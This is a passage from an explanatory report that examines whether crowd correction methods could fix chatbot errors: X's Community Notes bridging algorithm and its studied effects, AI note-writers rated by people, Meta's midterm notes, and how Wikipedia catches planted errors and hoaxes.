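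Another problem is that chatbot users may divide over something other than politics, such as whether they like long or short answers. On political notes, a single division seems to explain much of the disagreement. Goyal and colleagues point out that one left-right dimension explains more than 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. The software would find whichever division best explained the chatbot ratings and favor corrections that both sides approved of. A correction that pleased both people who like long answers and people who like short ones would not have been tested for political bias.

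New raters are also a problem because the penalties keep their factors close to zero until enough ratings accumulate, so the model treats them as politically neutral. Goyal and colleagues consider this a weakness even on X, since approval from neutral raters affects a note's score most. A new system for chatbots would treat almost everyone as neutral at first.

### Rating claims instead of answers

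Suppose 10,000 Arizonans get the old ballot deadline, each in slightly different words. If each person rates only their own answer, the table has 10,000 columns with at most one rating in each. If claim matching can recognise that the answers all make the same claim, the table needs only one column, for a note about that claim, which anyone can rate, including people who never asked the question. If the same people also rated notes about Utah's identification rule and the Wedgewood polls, the table would eventually look like X's, with many ratings in each column and many raters shared between columns.

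A company could also show a single private answer to ten volunteers, with the user's permission. That would produce overlapping ratings, but they would correct only one answer for one reader. If a chatbot gave 12 million wrong answers a week, as in the earlier illustration, ten ratings for each would come to 120 million a week, compared with about 1.7 million a week for the political notes in Goyal's data. And volunteers can't rate only the wrong answers unless somebody has already identified them.

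X has trouble finding enough raters even for notes on public posts. In June 2026, 54% of its undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, which effectively kept them from appearing. A system for chatbots would therefore have to save its raters for claims that reach many users.

### Does agreement between camps mean that a note is true?

The algorithm never checks a note against the facts, but its designers believe the notes it selects are usually accurate. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team behind the system, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues explain that people who have often disagreed tend to agree that a note is helpful only when it is also very accurate.

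Approval from people a note counts against can be stronger evidence that it is true than approval from people it favours, because opponents have a reason to look for mistakes. Suppose the camp a note favours approves of it 90% of the time if it is true and 80% of the time if it is false, because its members don't check it carefully. The opposing camp approves 50% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. If raters decide independently, two approvals from the favoured camp are only 1.3 times as likely for a true note as for a false one (81% against 64%), while one approval from each camp is 5.6 times as likely (45% against 8%).

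Wojcik and colleagues tested the selected notes in a December 2021 survey of Twitter users. People who saw notes chosen by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. Those who saw notes chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree. Republicans found the bridging notes more helpful by about 10 percentage points, and Democrats by about 3.

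This is good evidence that bridging selects notes that persuade people in both parties. It is weaker evidence that the notes are true, because a persuasive false note would also have scored well. Wojcik and colleagues warn that notes are "not guaranteed to meet a minimum bar of accuracy". The team also used this survey to choose between algorithms, which tends to exaggerate how well the best one performs. In the next survey the effect was 26%, although that survey also included notes that scored too low for publication.

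Bridging can approve a false note or block a true one. It approves a false note when both camps make the same mistake. With the Arizona deadline, raters from both parties could have trusted the same outdated pages, since neither side had a political reason to doubt them. In the arithmetic above, an opponent's approval would then be no stronger evidence than a friend's. Resnick's experiment with shared links shows this is a real risk.

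A true note may not be shown if one camp won't accept it. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs some agreement across party lines and might be unable to find good notes on very divisive topics. Baxter's interviewer, from the magazine *Asterisk*, looked through notes with highly polarised ratings and found that they tended to be general, such as one saying that the 2020 election was decided fairly, which is true but which a large group of raters rejects. Successful notes tended to correct a specific statistic or point out that a photo was three years old.

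Raters can also stop agreeing on a note even when the facts haven't changed. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that corrected an unfounded story about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached helpful status in about three hours. The account that posted the story then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and about a day later the note lost its status.

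Coleman, who leads the product, defends leaving such notes out. He argues that a correct note informs few people if half the audience considers it biased, and that it may reduce trust in all the other notes. This policy is reasonable for a label under someone else's post, but harder to defend for a chatbot, because the company is responsible for the chatbot's answer. If raters can't agree on a correction, the company still has to decide how its model should answer the next person who asks.

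Cross-party approval seems to be fairly good evidence that a note is not merely partisan. The absence of a visible note is very poor evidence that the original statement was true, because a note can also stay hidden if it gets too few ratings or one camp dislikes it.

### Errors without a political side

Many chatbot errors, such as the wrong labetalol dose, have nothing to do with politics. Liberals and conservatives have no obvious reason to rate a correction of that dose differently.

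In such cases, bridging gives about the same result as an ordinary average. If 70% of each camp in the earlier example approve of a note, the fit gives it an intercept of 0.7 and a factor of zero, and a simple vote count also gives 70%. There is no partisan bias to remove, so the accuracy of the result depends on how much the raters know about drug doses.

Bridging may even be less strict than usual on topics that don't divide raters. Baxter, who led the work on the algorithm, says that bridging "almost works better in a polarized setting". Opponents are quick to find faults in a note on a divisive topic, but when everyone already agrees, raters will call a note helpful even if it is less well written or has a weaker source. A wrong correction of a drug dose has no opponents looking for faults, so a false note with a confident tone and a respectable-looking link might pass easily.

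Catching such errors requires raters who know the subject or will look it up. X's extra rule about notes that raters mark as incorrect might help a little, since objections from unexpected people can stop a note that most raters like. But several pharmacists would have to come across the note and mark it as incorrect.

Some medical topics, such as Covid, divide people politically, and bridging should help with those as it does with election claims. A system for chatbots would probably need both bridging for disputed claims and qualified reviewers for technical ones.

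### Giving reliable raters more weight

The standard formula gives every rater who passes the filters the same influence on a note's quality, once leniency and viewpoint are accounted for. Goyal and colleagues propose to change that. Their quality-sensitive matrix factorization adds one number per rater, *ρ<sub>u</sub>*, which multiplies the note's intercept:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + \rho_u\, i_n + f_u f_n$$

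To estimate *ρ<sub>u</sub>*, the software subtracts the general mean, the rater's leniency and the effect of viewpoint from the rater's past ratings. It then measures how closely the remainder correlates with the estimated quality of the notes. There is hardly any correlation for someone who clicks at random, or for someone who calls every note helpful, since leniency already explains all of that person's ratings. Both get a low *ρ<sub>u</sub>*, so their ratings count for less when the software scores a note.

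Every rater starts with an influence of 1, as in the standard model, and most stay close to it. In the 2024 data, the median rater had 1.01 times the standard influence, the bottom 1% had 0.48 times or less, and the top 1% had at least 1.45 times.

Goyal and colleagues show that a more obvious approach, trusting the raters whose behaviour is easiest to predict, backfires. Statisticians often treat measuring instruments this way, but strict partisans are very predictable, so they would gain influence, while thoughtful raters who don't fit neatly on a left-right line would lose it.

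Raters do seem to differ in quality sensitivity. The researchers split each person's ratings into two random halves and estimated quality sensitivity from each. The two estimates correlated at 0.41 across everyone with at least 20 ratings and at 0.89 among people with 500 or more, so the estimates are much more reliable for the most active raters than for those with few ratings.

The new model's main benefit is speed. It needed about 27% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy at 20 ratings, and 40% fewer to match its accuracy at 160. If the reduction were similar at ten ratings, a note could appear after seven or eight.

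The gain may be smaller in practice. The researchers tested only notes that eventually collected at least 200 ratings, not notes that struggle to reach ten. They also judged each model against its own later estimates, so a model that settled quickly on a wrong answer would have scored well. Their standard model used only the formula, without the filter that X uses to drop unreliable raters, so X may already have part of the gain.

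They dealt with the second problem by generating artificial ratings for notes whose true quality they had set themselves. When 30% of the raters were bad, the new model's error was about a quarter lower than the standard model's. They also simulated attacks in which groups of raters from one camp gave the lowest rating to good notes favoured by the other. The scores of the targeted notes still moved, but 8% to 39% less than in the standard model, depending on the size of the groups. A patient attacker could also earn influence with honest ratings before attacking.

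For private AI conversations, the method would use each volunteer's time more efficiently, but it would still need shared claims. This is because it can only identify reliable raters by comparing their ratings with quality estimates based on many other ratings.

It also doesn't solve the problem of the drug dose. Goyal and colleagues discuss an expert who spots a flaw that most raters miss. The expert gains influence if later ratings move toward the expert's view. But if a pharmacist keeps rejecting popular notes that give wrong doses, and the other raters never learn that the doses are wrong, the software would score the pharmacist as a poor judge of notes.

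## What has Community Notes achieved with human and AI writers?

X has shown notes to all its users since late 2022. It publishes the notes and ratings, so researchers can track what happens to each note and its post. They have found that notes have large effects on the posts that get them. But most misleading posts never get a note, and a typical note arrives after most of the sharing has happened. Since September 2025, AI accounts have also been writing notes, but people still do all the rating.

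### What happens to a post once a note appears

In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) measured how visible notes affect sharing. They followed 237,677 English-language posts on which contributors had proposed notes between October 2022 and June 2024. They paired each post that got a visible note with one that had similar content and a similar author but no visible note. They compared how the number of reposts changed in the two groups around the time the note appeared, a design called difference-in-differences.

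Before that time, reposts in the two groups moved in parallel. Afterwards, the posts with notes got 62.0% fewer reposts than expected from the comparison posts. The reduction was 38.6% in the first hour and rose to 68.2% by the twelfth. The published version of the study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, reports an average reduction of 61.2%.

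A second study, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025), used a different method, comparing each post with a weighted blend of other posts that had been spreading in the same way. It found a smaller effect, with reposts falling by 46.1% and likes by 44.1%. Most of the gap between the studies seems to come from timing. Slaughter's team studied March to June 2023, and Chuai's estimates for those four months range from 45.6% to 55.2%. The effect grew as the programme aged, from 24.5% in its first month to 70.5% after 21 months.

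Views fell by less than reposts did, which suggests that reposts fell partly because many people who saw the post chose not to share it, and not only because X showed it to fewer people.

Raters never agreed on the notes proposed for the comparison posts in Chuai's study, so those posts are an imperfect match for the ones that displayed notes. If raters agree most easily about blatant falsehoods, readers may have been losing interest in the noted posts anyway. But that wouldn't explain why reposts dropped just when the notes appeared.

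Authors also deleted 17.3% of the posts with visible notes, compared with 9.8% of the others. The University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* describes a separate study with a smaller difference, in which authors were 32% more likely to delete posts with public notes.

Neither result transfers easily to chatbots, because a private answer has no repost count and no author can withdraw it once the user has read it. These studies also didn't measure whether a correction changes the reader's mind, which is what matters in a chat.

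### From one note to the whole programme

The 61.2% reduction applies only to reposts that would have come after the note. In Chuai's data, the median visible note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, and the mean was 61.4 hours because some notes came very late. Posts with visible notes received half of the reposts from their first 36 hours within 6.25 hours.

As a rough estimate, if the rate of reposting halved every 6.25 hours, about 87% of all reposts would have happened by the time the median note appeared. Cutting the remaining 13% by 61.2% would reduce the total by only 8%.

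Notes reduce reposts more when they appear sooner. Those that appeared 4 to 8 hours after the post cut later reposts by 68.0%, compared with 46.1% for those that took 20 to 24 hours. According to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026), the published study estimates that the programme as a whole reduced total engagement by 14.9%, and that notes had less impact on political posts and high-profile accounts. The estimate uses data only on posts with at least one proposed note, so it doesn't cover misleading posts that contributors never wrote about.

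In a chat, any crowd correction will be late for the first reader, who sees the answer within seconds. But delay may matter less for later readers than on X. A viral post gets most of its views within a day, whereas voters ask about ballot deadlines for weeks, so a correction that took 18 hours would still be in time for most of them.

### Are the notes accurate?

A note can slow the spread of a post even if the note is false. The main evidence on accuracy is a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, in which Matthew Allen, Nimit Desai and colleagues examined notes about Covid-19 vaccines. They found that 97% of the notes were entirely accurate, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

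This is a very good result, but vaccines are a favourable subject because contributors can cite a large body of official evidence. The same paper mentions a comparison by Zhao and Naaman in which the crowd was faster than professional fact-checkers but tended to build on their work on common misleading claims. Some of the crowd's accuracy may therefore depend on professionals, whom Meta no longer pays to check posts in the United States.

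Some proposed notes are wrong, and one spread without ever being approved. In late 2025, a contributor proposed a note saying that an MSNBC clip of large crowds in Boston dated from 2017, when it actually showed a protest in October 2025. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the note was still a draft, visible only to certain users, when screenshots of it began to circulate. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, which has since been deleted. The rating system correctly never approved the note, but showing drafts to thousands of contributors still risks spreading false ones. A chatbot company that showed raters unapproved corrections would run the same risk.

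### How many misleading posts get a note?

Estimates of coverage depend heavily on which posts a study starts from. De, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, started from every post on which anyone had proposed a note by 2 October 2024, more than 738,000 in all. On 91% of them, no note ever won enough support to appear. (The paper also says that 12.5% of these posts did get a visible note, which would leave 87.5% without one, so "about nine in ten" is the safest reading.)

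This figure measures how often volunteers' work on a post never reaches the public. It doesn't quite measure coverage, because contributors also propose notes on posts that aren't misleading, and some notes shouldn't be published.

Other studies start from posts already judged false. Before the 2024 US election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that tracks online speech, collected 283 posts with misleading claims about the election. According to Fortune (2024), 209 of them, or 74%, displayed no accurate note.

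Before the 2026 midterms, NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, similarly checked whether posts on X that made false claims about the elections had notes. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that 93.1% had none and only 13 had one. The article doesn't give the sample size, but these figures imply a total of 188 or 189 posts. The posts without notes included at least four false claims by Elon Musk, who owns X.

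Both organisations found that most of the false election posts they examined had no correction. The difference between 26% and 7% is not evidence of a decline in coverage, because each organisation chose posts by its own method, neither sampled X at random, and posts that attract a watchdog's attention may be unusually divisive.

The notes were also concentrated on a few claims. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026), posts spreading 23 of the 27 falsehoods went unflagged, which implies that all 13 notes were about the other four. Claim matching could have copied those notes to every post that repeated the four claims, but there was no approved note to copy for the other 23.

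### Where the process breaks down

NewsGuard's figure doesn't show which stage failed when corrections were missing, but in at least one prominent case it was clearly the rating.

In June 2026, a false rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in one batch of ballots. Contributors wrote about fifty notes to correct it. DiResta recounts in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that none of them appeared, because the raters couldn't agree even on facts that anyone could verify. Writing more notes would therefore have done little to help.

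Contributors also don't prioritize claims by how much harm they might do. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, looked at notes on posts about the 2024 election and found that the posts with the most notes were about celebrity endorsements, which are easy to check and fairly uncontroversial. Another 41 notes were on spam posts about X turning its like button into a ballot box. Plenty of checkable claims received no notes, including hundreds that users had shared in X's own "Election Integrity" community.

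### Notes that appear and then vanish

X keeps collecting ratings after a note appears and takes the note down if its score falls too far. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) tracked 43,782 notes that had appeared by mid-2024. Of these, 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared.

The odds that a note would disappear were about 18% higher for political posts than for posts on other subjects, about 17% higher for health posts, and about 31% lower for science posts. Notes on posts by verified accounts and by accounts with many followers were less stable.

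Displaying a note changes who rates it and how. The number of ratings jumped by 39.3% as soon as a note appeared, and by 89.5% for notes that later disappeared. Raters whose past ratings resembled the note writer's became more supportive of the note, while those whose past ratings opposed the writer's became more negative. The opposing group gave only about 8% of the ratings in the hours around a note's appearance.

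The researchers then reran X's algorithm without the later ratings from opponents, and scores rose most for the notes that had vanished. They conclude that polarised voting explains much of the instability and poor quality explains less.

That conclusion is plausible but not proven. They didn't check whether the vanished notes were accurate, and removing the critics' ratings would raise the score of a false note too. Bridging-based rating is supposed to give weight to such objections. The best evidence for their conclusion is that the critics were especially negative about notes that cited high-quality sources. The data end before March 2025, when X was holding back notes that a second model predicted would lose their status, so the share that vanish may have changed.

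On X, a note can disappear from a post within days if raters change their minds. This would be more awkward for chatbots, because a company might already have sent the correction to thousands of users and would then have to decide whether to send another message withdrawing it.

### Meta's notes in the 2026 midterms

Meta ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025, and the 2026 midterms were the first nationwide vote held under its own version of Community Notes. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) covers 6,519 notes that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads between 4 October and 3 November. An AI model sorted the notes by subject. Mantzarlis checked 5% of the results by hand and agreed with 90% of those. About a quarter of the notes (1,669) dealt with US politics.

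Some of these notes corrected claims by politicians, whose posts Meta used to bar its professional fact-checkers from checking. But many notes gave opinions or context that readers didn't need, rather than checking facts. A count of visible notes therefore overstates how many errors the crowd corrected.

The count works out to about 210 notes a day, and Meta gives an average of 240. X was showing roughly 250 a day in June 2026, judging by its team's published figures. The totals are similar even though Meta's platforms are much larger. They aren't fully comparable, because X's figure is worldwide and Meta's leaves out a recent expansion to Latin America.

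Nobody outside Meta can calculate the coverage, delay or stability of its notes. The company publishes only a page linking to about 40 recent notes that raters found helpful, and Mantzarlis built the larger collection from a data feed behind that page. The feed leaves out notes that failed. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, understood Meta to have promised data comparable to X's.

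Despite this, Meta is extending the system to 16 Spanish-speaking countries, where it began testing notes in September 2026 as a step toward replacing professional fact-checking. The Straits Times reports that the Oversight Board has said notes are not an adequate replacement.

### How AI accounts write notes

X opened note writing to AI in September 2025. Anyone can now connect a program that receives posts users have questioned and proposes notes on them. X labels these notes as AI-generated for the contributors who rate them, and they need approval from the same people under the same rating formula as any other note.

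*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (X's team, 2026) sets out the rules for AI writers. A new account first submits 50 trial notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass an automatic check for abuse. Another model estimates whether each note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion, and accounts with too many poor scores are rejected. Of the 65 accounts that began this process, 32 later submitted notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active.

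After that, an account's daily limit depends on the share of its notes that reach helpful status minus the share that raters reject. An account with a net score of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. Human writers average 1.4% (10.4% helpful minus 9.0% rejected), so an AI writer has to do far better than the average human writer to operate at scale.

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 enrolled AI accounts by March 2026. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator. Those eight accounts may represent fewer than eight separate writers, since X's own AI writer runs several accounts.

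### Do raters like AI notes?

The most careful comparison is Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). From November 2025 to January 2026, they ran their own AI writer on X. One model searched the web and X for evidence, and a second decided whether each post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The AI writer wrote no note for 29.0% of posts because they didn't seem misleading, and none for another 6.9% for lack of evidence.

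The program wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on posts in that set, but only about half of the posts had both kinds of note. The notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Reached helpful status and appeared | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Reached "not helpful" status | 1.12% | 4.13% |
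| Average score from people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Individual raters preferred the AI notes. Those near the middle of X's viewpoint scale rated AI notes about 10 percentage points higher, on average, than human notes. The advantage shrank toward both extremes, more steeply on the right.

But fewer of the AI notes appeared, which Li and Bakker attribute to timing. X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. Later notes collect fewer ratings, and X's formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero, so a good note can fail because it came late.

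To remove this disadvantage, they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes scored higher, as the last row shows, but the difference is small. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings were equal 71.0% of the time. The AI note got the higher rating 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%.

Raters more often praised the AI notes for good sources and less often called them biased. But they more often said an AI note wasn't needed (36.6% of critical ratings, versus 25.7% for human notes), often because the program had treated a joke or a personal opinion as a factual claim. Raters marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often.

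None of this directly measures accuracy, and raters could see which notes came from AI, which may have affected their ratings. But the AI notes had their clearest advantages on health, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where good sources are plentiful. Many of the questions people ask chatbots are about such topics, so drafting corrections to the answers shouldn't be the main difficulty.

AI can also help raters agree. De and colleagues used a model to write 100 versions of a "Supernote", each combining several failed notes on a post. A second model, trained on 2.1 million past ratings, predicted how a varied jury of contributors would rate each version. In an experiment with 100 posts, participants preferred the winning version to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. The experiment was not run on X, where raters would first have had to come across the notes.

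### What X's own AI writer needs from people

X's team runs the largest AI writer, the Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became visible, but its notes received only 22% of all ratings. It therefore needed about a quarter as many ratings per visible note as all other writers did.

It gets this result mostly by being selective. A first model uses signs such as views, replies and reposts to estimate which posts are likely to get a visible note. Two writing models then research each selected post and draft notes. Further models reject drafts that have weak sources or resemble notes that recently failed. Once a note is out for rating, another program checks its ratings every minute and can delete the note after as few as three ratings if they suggest it won't succeed.

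Drafting now takes so little effort that the writer produced about 240,000 drafts in four weeks, including second attempts and revisions. It submitted about 40,000 notes, and about 3,600 of them appeared.

The writer is also fast. On posts where someone else also proposed a note, it proposed its own first 60% of the time. X's daily total of visible notes, from both humans and AI, rose 86.0% between September 2025 and September 2026.

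These results come from the team that built the AI writer and runs the system it writes for, which creates its own risks of manipulation. The paper measures whether raters approved of the notes and doesn't test their accuracy. Because the AI writer chooses posts where a note is likely to succeed, its high success rate reflects its choice of posts as well as the quality of its writing.

### Are volunteers giving way to AI?

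X's team says the AI notes add to human work. Among posts with a visible note in June, 42% had no note from a human writer and 30% had none from an AI. The team's explanation for the 42% is that volunteers saw a good AI note and felt no need to write another. Another possible explanation is that fewer volunteers were writing notes.

The published totals suggest that human writers' output of visible notes probably fell by at least a tenth after AI writers arrived, while the total nearly doubled. If X showed 100 notes a day before then, an 86% increase would make that 186. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of them in September, as it had in June, everyone else together wrote about 89.

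Some of that decline may be due to Grok, the chatbot built into X. Anyone who doubts a post can reply with a question such as "@grok is this true?" and get an answer without involving a contributor. X treats these questions as a sign that a post may need a note and sends such posts to AI writers. A user who might once have looked for evidence and written a note can now ask Grok instead, and an AI writer may write the note.

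Volunteers who still write notes have also begun to use Grok as a source. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of human notes linked to Grok's account on X, while 1.6% linked to Reuters. If many people relied on the same model, the crowd would lose some of its independence.

These figures are consistent with Grok displacing volunteer work, but they don't isolate its effect. The AI writers may have discouraged contributors, or contributors may have lost motivation after seeing nine in ten of their notes fail. A direct test would compare how much the same people wrote before and after they started asking Grok.

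### Why private answers would struggle to attract raters

Community Notes already required many human ratings before AI writers arrived. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs used data containing 35 million ratings and 43,782 notes that appeared, or about 800 ratings for each visible note. More than three quarters of the ratings went to notes that never appeared. Even if a system for chatbots matched the Community Writer and needed only a quarter as many ratings, it would need about 200 for each approved correction.

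More drafts can't reduce the time raters spend and may increase it, because raters also have to review the weak drafts that reach them. This is why X limits how many notes an AI account can submit, and why its own AI writer discards most of its drafts before anyone sees them.

X's methods for conserving ratings depend on posts being public. The model that selects posts uses the number of people who have viewed, shared or replied to them, and AI writers receive lists of posts that users have asked about. Even so, many notes get too few ratings to appear, and the Community Writer skips some posts because too few people will see them. Only one person sees a chatbot's private answer, so the same rules would exclude it.

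Raters on X have reasons to take part that private chats don't offer. They see notes on posts they have read, often about subjects they already argue over, and X's team thinks they enjoy seeing a note they rated appear in public. Someone who approves a correction to a stranger's chat would never see it delivered.

A chatbot company could replace some of these signals with its own counts of how many users received each false claim. It could also use a simulated jury like the one in *Supernotes* to discard weak drafts first. On posts outside its training data, that jury picked the note that raters found most helpful 70% of the time. But it was trained on ratings of public posts, and it predicts raters' approval rather than accuracy.

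An AI writer could have drafted the correction about the Arizona ballot deadline within minutes of finding the state law. The company would then have needed ten or more people with different political views to read the draft, and preferably to check the law. A widely shared post about the deadline might have attracted those people on X, but for a chat the company would have to recruit them and give them a reason to come back for the next claim.

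## How does Wikipedia correct errors, and do the corrections reach AI answers?

Almost anyone can edit a Wikipedia article. The change usually appears at once, without prior approval, and anyone who disagrees can undo it. Chatbots draw on Wikipedia, so a volunteer who corrects an article may improve the answers of several AI models without seeing any users' conversations.

### What happens to an edit

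Wikipedia saves every version of every article. This edit history shows which account made each change and when, and lets editors restore an earlier version with a click or two, which Wikipedians call reverting.

Programs examine a new edit first. ClueBot NG, an automated account on the English Wikipedia, estimates how closely each edit resembles past vandalism and reverts the closest matches within seconds. Volunteer patrollers check a public list of recent changes for problems the programs missed. Other editors keep watchlists of articles they care about and see each change to them, so an edit about ballot signatures might reach someone who knows election law.

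Editors who disagree can argue on the article's talk page. They rarely have to settle who is more expert, because the sourcing rules let them ask for evidence instead. Stanford FSI's *Inauthentic Editing* summarises the rules for biographies of living people as requiring a link to a reliable source for every statement and forbidding original research. An editor who doubts a sentence but can't disprove it can add a "citation needed" tag to warn readers and ask others to check it.

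Most of Wikipedia's error correction depends on a page that stays in one place and reads the same for everyone. Without it, editors would have no earlier version to restore, nothing to put on a watchlist and nowhere to attach a tag or a discussion. Automated filters and sourcing rules are easier to move to private chats. A company could screen each answer with a second program before the user sees it, or require a source for every factual claim, though no second person would check whether the source supports the claim.

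### Planting errors to see who notices

In August 2004 Alexander Halavais, then an assistant professor at the University at Buffalo, put 13 errors into 13 Wikipedia articles. The errors ranged from obvious to subtle, according to CommerceNet. He planned to fix any that remained after a couple of weeks, but editors removed all 13 in less than three hours. According to the *Chronicle of Higher Education* article that Jerz quotes, this was thanks to volunteers who regularly check the list of recent changes.

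That result is weaker evidence of editors' ability to spot errors than it seems, because Wikipedia lists everything an account has done, so an editor who caught one of Halavais's errors could find the others in a minute or two. A history of Wikipedia on the site English Gratis records criticism of his method and the editors' warning to him to stop "falsifying information".

The philosopher P.D. Magnus ran a similar test in November and December 2007, but tried to make his edits harder to trace. His *Fibs in Wikipedia* lists 36 false claims that he added to articles about philosophers. Within 48 hours, editors had removed 15 of them and flagged three as doubtful, but had not fixed the other 18. *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson, 2008) reports a median response time of 2 hours 15 minutes, and about twice that for less prominent articles.

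| Article | False claim | What editors did |
|---|---|---|
| Søren Kierkegaard | A wild dog mauled him as a boy | Removed it after 2 minutes |
| Ludwig Wittgenstein | He paid fines for using strychnine on squirrels | Removed it after 2 hours 36 minutes |
| Nicolas Malebranche | His tutor was the philosopher Pierre Gassendi | Flagged it after 45 hours 27 minutes |
| Immanuel Kant | Friends passed around his much-admired poems | Nothing |
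| J.M.E. McTaggart | He owned the sword that cut off Tycho Brahe's nose | Nothing |

Some of the claims that survived were on very well-known subjects (Kant, Hume, Descartes and Nietzsche among them), and some were ridiculous. Survival also depended partly on luck. Magnus invented letters to "Victoria Regina" for both Nietzsche and the much less famous Thomas Hill Green. An editor removed Green's after five hours while undoing three of the false claims in a row, but Nietzsche's stayed. Another patroller also undid three in a row, so six of the 15 removals may come from only two discoveries.

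Vandalism can help get other errors corrected by drawing a careful reader to the page. The false claim that Hume wrestled with local sportsmen had lasted 52 hours when an unrelated vandal turned a few sentences of the article into sexual nonsense. Two minutes after undoing this, an editor noticed the wrestling claim and flagged it.

Magnus (2023) repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and got "surprisingly similar results", even though Wikipedia and its community have changed a great deal since 2007.

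Errors that survive the first two days can last much longer. Gregory Kohs planted misinformation in 30 articles over several months, including a claim that Ecuadorian students led hikes in the Galápagos Islands in three-piece suits. *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist* (Durusau, 2015) quotes his finding that 63% of the misinformation lasted for weeks or months.

### Why the first hour matters so much

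Researchers who test Wikipedia by planting errors plant only a few, and they choose what to write. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, instead studied hoaxes that other people had created. They collected 21,218 articles that editors of the English Wikipedia eventually flagged and deleted because they described invented people, places, events and other things.

Trusted volunteers check 80% of new articles within an hour of creation and 95% within a day. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of that check. Detection then slowed, reaching 92% after a day, 94% after a week and 96% after a month. About one hoax in a hundred lasted more than a year. A hoax that got through its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of at least another year.

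The programs and the patrollers check text when it is new. Once a false sentence gets past them, it looks like any other, and its removal depends on a reader who knows better or decides to check. An opinion piece in The Signpost (2013), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, argued that editors' tools kept crude vandalism under control but that false information could get through on pages no experienced editor was watching.

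For 17 years, Wikipedia had an article about an American composer called Jacob Isaacson, who seems never to have existed. In *Seventeen year Wikipedia hoax*, levon003 (2026) describes nominating it for deletion after searches of Google, Google Scholar and the Internet Archive turned up only a 2008 film festival listing that mentioned him.

Kumar's figures make Wikipedia look somewhat better at catching hoaxes than it is, because they exclude hoaxes that nobody has found. They also exclude false statements inside genuine articles, like those Magnus planted, because Wikipedia has no way to mark a single fact as a hoax.

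Many hoaxes survive because they look like real articles. Kumar and colleagues showed people pairs of one real article and one hoax, and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web or following links. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers' program got 86% of the same pairs right. People tended to trust articles with proper formatting, while the program also used the creator's editing record and how often other articles had mentioned the subject.

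Wikipedia's automated filters mostly speed up corrections. One of them, ClueBot NG, stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these outages as natural experiments. The time it took to revert bad edits almost doubled. Editors reverted a smaller share of edits while the bot was down, but they eventually reverted the ones they had missed, because the bad edits were still on the page weeks later. If a filter for chatbot answers failed for a week, users would already have taken in that week's false answers, and nobody would come across them afterwards.

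### One fix for every later reader

The simplest explanation of why errors last on little-read Wikipedia pages is that few people see them. Suppose one reader in a thousand notices a particular false claim and removes it. On average, about a thousand people read the claim first. An article with 100 views a day reaches a thousand views in ten days. An article with three views a day, the median for the hoaxes Kumar studied that lasted at least a week, takes about 11 months.

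The number of readers doesn't fully explain how long a hoax lasts. Kumar and colleagues found that longer-lived hoaxes got slightly fewer views per day but more in total, and 24 of them passed 10,000 views. If every hoax were equally easy to spot, popular and obscure ones would collect about the same total before someone caught them. Presumably some hoaxes are so well made that far fewer than one reader in a thousand sees through them.

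Suppose one person in a thousand notices an error. On Wikipedia, that person can correct the page for later readers. A chatbot user can object and may get a better answer, but the other 999 keep the wrong one. The next thousand people to ask will probably get it too, because the objection changed neither the model nor its source page. The company might later use such objections in training, but the user can't make that happen.

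Wikipedia also improved because its editors changed how they worked. Magnus (2023), in *It took me years to write it*, recounts a talk in which the computer scientist Jim Hendler compared the early panic about Wikipedia with the panic about AI. Hendler argued that people lowered their standards for Wikipedia, but that its community also changed its culture and practices to meet some of the criticism. Magnus adds that ChatGPT has no culture or practices in the same sense. Its developers can change it, but its users can't use a talk page to agree on a new rule.

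### Correcting what the models read

Volunteers can correct a chatbot indirectly by correcting the public pages it draws on. Those pages can affect its answers through training or search.

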